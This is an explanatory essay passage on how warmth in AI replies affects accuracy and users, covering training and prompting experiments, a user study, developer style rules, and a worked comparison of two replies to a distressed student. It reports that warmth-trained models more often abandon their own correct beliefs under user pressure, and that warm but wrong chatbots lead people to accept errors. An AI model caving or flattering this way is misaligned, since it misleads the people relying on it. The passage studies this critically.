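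A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does harm performance when a model applies it everywhere. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. In one version every reply was warm, while in the other the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm against users' mistaken views, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth did little harm on most tests, but it lowered scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. With the varied tone, the changes on that test were −8, +20 and −6 points.

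Instructions gave a similar result for GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to be warm in every reply lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, whereas a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested. Part of the drop could be an artifact, because the test requires an exact match and friendly phrasing might prevent a correct answer from matching. Results for Llama were more mixed. The constant-warmth prompt raised its school mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score.

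Warmth may make readers less likely to reject a wrong answer, even if it doesn't make the model less accurate. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, although they were free to check other sources. But in the flood-barrier experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions about the budget. That scenario was fictional, so participants had no facts to check and nothing to lose.

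### What developers write down

Developers' written rules treat filler and warmth separately. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against uninformative text, which seems to rule out the "Good question" that OpenAI added to ChatGPT two months earlier. The same edition has guidance for replying to people in distress, which OpenAI summarises as "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". A model that followed this guidance would avoid the error in the flat-Earth example but could still express sympathy.

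Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a rule on unnecessary caveats, but it also allows the model to choose what to emphasise and to frame bad news compassionately, as long as the result isn't misleading. The model therefore has to judge whether a kind sentence is worth including.

Moonshot AI's technical report on its model Kimi K2 (2025) includes a more specific grading rubric, which discourages opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, such as "Good question!" A judge can check for this much more easily than for padding in general, but the rule doesn't cover stock sympathy or praise at the end of an answer.

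### A reply to someone in distress

Suppose a student writes: "I emptied the recycle bin and my thesis was in it. It's due in three days. I feel so stupid, and now it's gone forever." Here are two constructed replies. The first is:

> Thank you so much for sharing this with me. Your feelings are completely valid. Don't worry, everything will be fine! Stop using the laptop, because new files can overwrite the old one. From another device, check your email and cloud storage for a copy. If there isn't one, ask your university's IT desk about recovering the file. You've got this, and I'm always here for you!

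The second gives the same three steps:

> I'm sorry, that's an awful thing to happen days before a deadline. The file may not be gone forever. I'd stop using the laptop, because new files can overwrite the old one. You could use another device to check your email and cloud storage for a copy. If there isn't one, you could ask your university's IT desk about recovering the file. This happens to careful people too, so I'd tell your supervisor today.

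Each reply has 66 words, of which 37 are the shared advice. The other 29 are courtesies, which do very different amounts of work.

| Sentence | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| "Thank you so much for sharing this with me." | None, and it delays urgent advice |
| "Your feelings are completely valid." | Little, and it could seem to confirm "I feel so stupid" |
| "Don't worry, everything will be fine!" | Possibly harmful, because nobody knows whether the file is recoverable |
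| "You've got this, and I'm always here for you!" | None beyond general encouragement |
| "I'm sorry, that's an awful thing to happen days before a deadline." | Acknowledges the particular problem |
| "It may not be gone forever." | Corrects a mistaken belief and gives a reason to try the steps |
| "This happens to careful people too, so tell your supervisor today." | Eases the shame that might stop the student from asking for help |

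A word limit can't distinguish these replies, and a length penalty would favor a reply with only the 37 words of advice. A ban on opening praise wouldn't help either, because neither opens with praise. A judge would have to assess whether each courteous sentence fits this student in particular, and whether the student would believe or do anything different without it.

The apology in the second reply is the hardest case. It fits the student's situation, but it gives no information and wouldn't change what the student does. A strict judge would cut it. Users in Derner and colleagues' experiment were satisfied with the friendly chatbot, which is some reason to keep the apology, although the experiment tested a whole style rather than a single sentence.
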